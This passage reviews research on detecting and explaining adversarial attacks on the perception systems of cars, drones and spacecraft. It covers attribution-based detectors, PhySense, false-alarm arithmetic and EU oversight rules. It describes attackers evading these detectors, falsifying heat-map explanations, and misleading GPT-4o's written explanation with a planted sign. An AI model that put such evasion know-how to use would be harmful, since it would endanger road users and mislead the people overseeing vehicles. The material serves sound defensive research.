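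Keeping a full record takes a lot of storage. At 20 frames a second, uncompressed 1080p video from one camera takes 7.5 gigabytes a minute. A vehicle can keep the last minute in a temporary buffer and save it permanently after an alarm or a crash. Compressing the frames would save space but could destroy evidence, because JPEG can remove faint adversarial noise. An investigator who runs the detector on the compressed frame might then find that it works correctly.

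### Adversarial training gives no warning

An adversarially trained detector returns the same kind of output as an ordinary one. If there is a patch on a stop sign, the detector reports a stop sign when it resists the attack and may report nothing when it fails. The operator does not learn about the patch in either case, and without an alarm the vehicle may overwrite the frames that show it.

Adversarial training makes the gradient of the loss, one of a network's internal calculations, easier for people to interpret. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as pictures, those from ordinary networks looked like random noise, while those from adversarially trained networks followed the edges and shapes of the object. This fits the earlier example of strong and weak clues, because a network that ignores thousands of weak clues is less likely to react to scattered pixels. Kaur, Cohen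 and Lipton (2019) found similarly meaningful gradients in networks protected by randomized smoothing, so the effect is not limited to adversarial training.

A clear gradient picture still doesn't explain a decision. Suppose a network recognises a stop sign by its shape and its lettering, either of which is enough on its own:

score = min(1, shape + lettering)

If both clues are fully present, each has the value 1 and the score is 1. Slightly weakening either clue leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero for both, even though they are the only reasons for the decision. The gradient measures the effect of a small change and doesn't show how the network reached its answer or whether somebody has already altered the image.

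Gradients can still help an investigator look for features that the network relies on too heavily. Calculating them takes an extra backward pass, which the investigator can run later on a stored frame.

### What a filtered image reveals

A defence that masks a patch can show the operator which part of the image it covered. A remote assistant who sees a mask over half a stop sign can check the original frame and may recognise both the sign and the sticker. Certified masking also gives a clue to where the patch is, because the label may change when a mask covers the patch. But the label can also change because a mask hides an important part of a real object.

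The region a defence marks as suspicious may not match the real patch. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, tested Jujutsu, which finds suspicious regions from the pixels that most influence the model's output. On average, the overlap between the marked region and the real patch was only 51% of the total area the two covered. If the two were the same size, about a third of the patch would be unmarked. Jujutsu also failed to detect 79.8% of the attacks, so an unmarked frame is weak evidence that there is no attack.

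A blur or JPEG compression reveals much less. An operator could subtract the filtered frame from the original to see what changed. But the difference would show almost every sharp edge in the scene, including railings, leaves and lettering, so the operator couldn't tell the attack from ordinary detail.

Purification can be more misleading, because its output looks like a normal photograph. When Yu, Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on driving images, it changed the label in 98.2% of attacked images but restored the correct one in only about a quarter. Some of the rebuilt vehicles had repeated patterns that looked like extra wheels. This purifier had learned from smaller images than the detector used, so one trained on images of the right size might do better. Even so, a remote assistant should see the original frame beside the purified one.

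### Disagreement and replay in an ensemble

An ensemble can report how far its members disagree. A message such as "four of ten detectors found a stop sign here" is easy to understand, but detectors can also disagree without an attack, for example when the sign is far away, half hidden by a branch or lit by a low sun. A patch that fools every member causes no disagreement, so agreement doesn't prove that the scene is safe.

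Reports from several vehicles can help distinguish glare from a sticker, because glare affects a sign at certain times of day while a sticker stays in place. If many cars report disagreement about the same sign in different weather, the fleet operator has good reason to send somebody to inspect it.

AdROD-II, the on-demand ensemble, could give an especially clear account because it tracks individual objects. Its log could record the frame in which the ordinary detector lost a stop sign and the frame in which the ensemble started. If the log also marked the sign's predicted position on each frame, an investigator could see where the software expected the sign to be.

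Repeating the calculation is harder because AdROD creates new detectors for every frame. The investigator can rebuild them only if the vehicle stored the random numbers or the seed that generated them. A 16-byte seed for each frame would take up only 1.2 megabytes an hour. The investigator would also need the original frame and the exact version of the generator. Even with these, a different processor may round numbers slightly differently, which could change the result for a box whose score is close to the threshold.

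The software should generate seeds with a cryptographic random number generator, so that an attacker who obtains the stored seeds can't predict new ones.

### Using explanations to detect attacks on a drone

Some researchers use explanations as input to an attack detector. They start with attributions, scores that estimate how much each input contributed to a network's output. A common method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from game theory:

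φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs without input i, and f(S) is the network's output when it has only the inputs in S. The formula averages the change in output when input i is added, over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Suppose a drone has an obstacle ahead and its goal to the left. With only the camera's depth image, the network would turn right at 20 degrees a second. With only the direction of the goal, it would turn left at 10, and with both it turns right at 16. The image therefore shifts the turn to the right by 20 if it is added first and by 26 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 23 to the right. The goal's attribution is 7 to the left, and the two add up to the actual turn of 16. Trying every order is impossible for thousands of pixels, so a faster method called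 DeepSHAP estimates the attributions by working backwards through the network and comparing the actual input with a set of reference inputs.

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) used such attributions to detect attacks on image classifiers. In one example, an attack made a network classify a car as a cat, and the attributions for the altered picture combined patterns typical of both classes. A separate network learned to recognise such unusual patterns.

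Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to drone guidance. They trained a simulated drone to fly around obstacles to a goal 20 m away. Its network used lidar depth images and the goal's direction and distance to set the drone's forward speed and turning rate. The attack made small changes to the depth images for five time steps in a row, because the drone could usually recover from a single wrong move.

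The drone completed 80% of its flights without an attack and 35% under attack. The study's summary gives a larger drop, from 97%, but that figure comes from flights with an extra safety layer that steers the drone away from obstacles. The team switched that layer off for the attacked flights.

The team tried three detectors. The times below cover calculating the attributions and running the detector for one time step.

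| Detector | Attributions used | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Every pixel | 56% | 13.2 s |
| Image network | Every pixel, shown as a picture | 80% | 13.5 s |
| Sequence network | 48 values from inside the guidance network, over ten time steps | 90–91% | 0.02 s |

The simple network was almost useless because it was about as accurate as guessing, which would be right half the time. The sequence network was fast enough to check every decision because it used 48 internal values instead of 163,840 pixels.

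The fastest detector also gives the pilot the least explanation. The picture of pixel attributions shows, for example, that the right edge of a column favours a right turn, and a person can compare this with the scene. The fastest detector instead reduces 48 internal values, which have no such meaning, to a single score between 0 and 1, so a pilot would receive an alarm without a reason.

Hickling and colleagues also produced a simpler summary that a pilot might find useful. They added the 48 values into one number for the image's influence on the turn, then plotted it beside the influence of the goal's direction and distance. The total closely matched the drone's turning command, apart from a small constant difference. A display based on this could show that the drone was turning right to avoid an obstacle even though its goal was to the left.

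False alarms are a serious problem for this detector because, in the published algorithm, each alarm stops the drone. Hickling and colleagues report overall accuracy but no separate false-alarm rate. If the sequence network wrongly flags 10% of clean inputs and the drone makes about 13 decisions a second, the network will raise more than one false alarm every second.

### From drones to spacecraft

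Later studies reported higher accuracy with similar detectors. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) tested a detector on software that estimates a spacecraft's position during docking. In simulation, the detector was right on 99.21% of frames on average, but it was trained and tested on the same one-step attack.

Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, tested another detector on a simulated Mars landing. Its accuracy averaged 96.35% but fell to 84% against the weakest attack. The lander still touched down safely in every test with that attack, so the detector's errors mattered less than the lower accuracy suggests. Against the strongest attack, the detector was right on 99.64% of inputs, but no landing succeeded. It recognised the attack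 but did not correct the lander's course. Like Hickling and colleagues, Wang and Aouf leave the response to a detected attack for future work.

Attributions can also help people review ordinary detections. In *DetDSHAP*, Hogan and Aouf (2025) used them to explain a YOLOv5 detector's output on drone images and to decide which parts of the network to remove to reduce computation. An analyst could use such a tool after a flight to see what the detector had relied on. However, Hogan and Aouf designed it to explain detections, and a detection caused by an attack might also come with a convincing explanation.

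### When the label doesn't fit the object

An explanation based on size and movement is easier to check. If a detector labels something a pedestrian but it is 4.5 m long and moves like a car, the label is probably wrong.

Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, compared an object's label with how its bounding box moved over time. *PhySense* checks more properties and also suggests a corrected label:

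1. The software estimates each object's position and size in three dimensions from the camera images.
2. It compares the size and surface texture with those of known classes, such as cars and pedestrians.
3. It identifies the object's behaviour, such as turning left, from its recent movement.
4. It looks for interactions with other objects, such as a car keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead.
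5. It combines this evidence, giving each kind a learned weight, and raises an alarm if the most likely label differs from the detector's.

In tests on two sets of driving recordings and one set of simulated videos, PhySense detected more than 99% of wrong labels and corrected at least 98%. It took 37 ms on average on a server with a powerful desktop GPU. Size was the most useful evidence. Without it, the share of corrected labels fell from 98% to 70%. The team also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, using patches on paper, screens and projectors. Accuracy was slightly lower in these recordings, mainly because passing objects blocked the camera's view.

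On nuScenes, one of the collections of recordings, Yu, Li and colleagues report that PhySense missed more than 5% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 99%. PhySense also raised false alarms for about 5% of objects on nuScenes and in the simulated videos, but none on the other collection. If a car meets ten new objects a minute, that is 30 false alarms an hour. In many of the errors, PhySense confused cars with trucks. This rarely matters for safety, so a developer could log these errors without alerting the driver.

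PhySense also resisted most attacks designed to evade it. When the attacker targeted its texture and behaviour checks, 12% of the attack patterns got past it at least once. When the attacker used only the final outputs as feedback, 7% did. Yu, Li and colleagues say that an attacker with more time and computing power could probably do better.

Among the defences described here, PhySense comes closest to giving an explanation that a remote assistant could use, because each piece of its evidence has an ordinary meaning. The software could display "labelled pedestrian, but has the size and movement of a car" beside the frame. Its designers tested whether it could correct labels, but they didn't test such a display. PhySense also starts with the objects the detector has found, so it has no label to check if a patch completely hides a stop sign from the detector.

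*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the results of different vision tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects and outlining them pixel by pixel. If the results conflict, an operator could compare the box and the outline on the original image.

### How false alarms add up

Even a very accurate monitor can raise too many alarms. At 20 frames a second, a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds. A remote assistant responsible for ten vehicles would receive a false alarm every five seconds.

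Almost none of these alarms would be genuine. Suppose a vehicle meets one three-second attack in 1,000 hours of driving. Even a monitor that detected all 60 attacked frames would, at the same false-alarm rate, also flag 72,000 clean ones. Fewer than one flagged frame in a thousand would show a real attack, and an operator who had learned this from experience might reasonably ignore a real alarm.

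The software can wait for several suspicious frames before it alerts the operator. Requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms from 72 an hour to about one every 14,000 hours if they were independent, but they tend to come in groups, because whatever confuses the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next. The real improvement would therefore be much smaller. Waiting also delays each alert by 100 ms.

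A developer might aim for no more than one false alarm in 100 hours, which is one in 7.2 million frames. Showing this with 95% confidence would take at least 300 hours of varied driving without a false alarm. No such test has been published for any of the monitors described so far.

Different people can also receive different alarms. The vehicle can save its buffered frames after any suspicious event, because an unnecessary recording only takes up storage. It can ask a remote assistant to look at events that last longer or affect an important object. A safety driver should hear an alarm only when the driver needs to act immediately.

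### Explanations can mislead

An attacker may be able to change an explanation as well as a decision. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered images so that the explanation changed almost as they wished while the network's output stayed nearly the same. It also describes a worst case in which both the output and the explanation are wrong. For example, a patch might hide a pedestrian from a vehicle while the heat map highlights an ordinary part of the road, and an investigator who trusted the heat map would look in the wrong place.

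Written explanations have the same weakness. In tests by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o's explanation cited the attacker's sign, so a remote assistant who read only that explanation might approve an unsafe manoeuvre.

Operators therefore need evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the attacked network. The original frame is the simplest example. A lidar image or a map showing a stop sign at the same place is harder to change with a printed patch. This evidence also helps when there is no attack and the explanation is wrong.

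It remains unclear whether these defences help people make better decisions. Hickling and colleagues, Wang and Aouf, and Yu, Li and colleagues measured how accurately software detected attacks, but did not test the alarms or explanations on operators. A useful experiment would show drivers, pilots and remote assistants the same clean and attacked scenes. Some participants would see only the video, some would also get an alarm, and others would get an alarm with the suspicious region marked. Researchers would then compare how quickly each group reacted, how many accidents it prevented and how often it intervened unnecessarily.

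### What European rules require

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems take effect in stages. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The system must keep logs automatically, and its developer must take suitable measures against adversarial examples, which the Act mentions by name.

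Most of these requirements don't apply directly to type-approved cars or to civil drones covered by EU aviation law, because those products fall mainly under their own safety legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under those laws. A drone may still carry another system that the Act covers directly, such as software that identifies people by their faces.

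UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a device that records events such as the system switching on or issuing a takeover request to the driver. It doesn't require the device to store the camera frames that led to those events. An investigator could therefore learn when the takeover request occurred, but might not be able to find the adversarial patch that caused it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance in 2024 on machine learning in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance separates explanations for engineers and investigators from those for people using the system during a flight, which should be clear, relevant to the task and available in time to be useful. The 13-second attribution picture from the drone study would probably come too late for a pilot, but an investigator could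 still use it.
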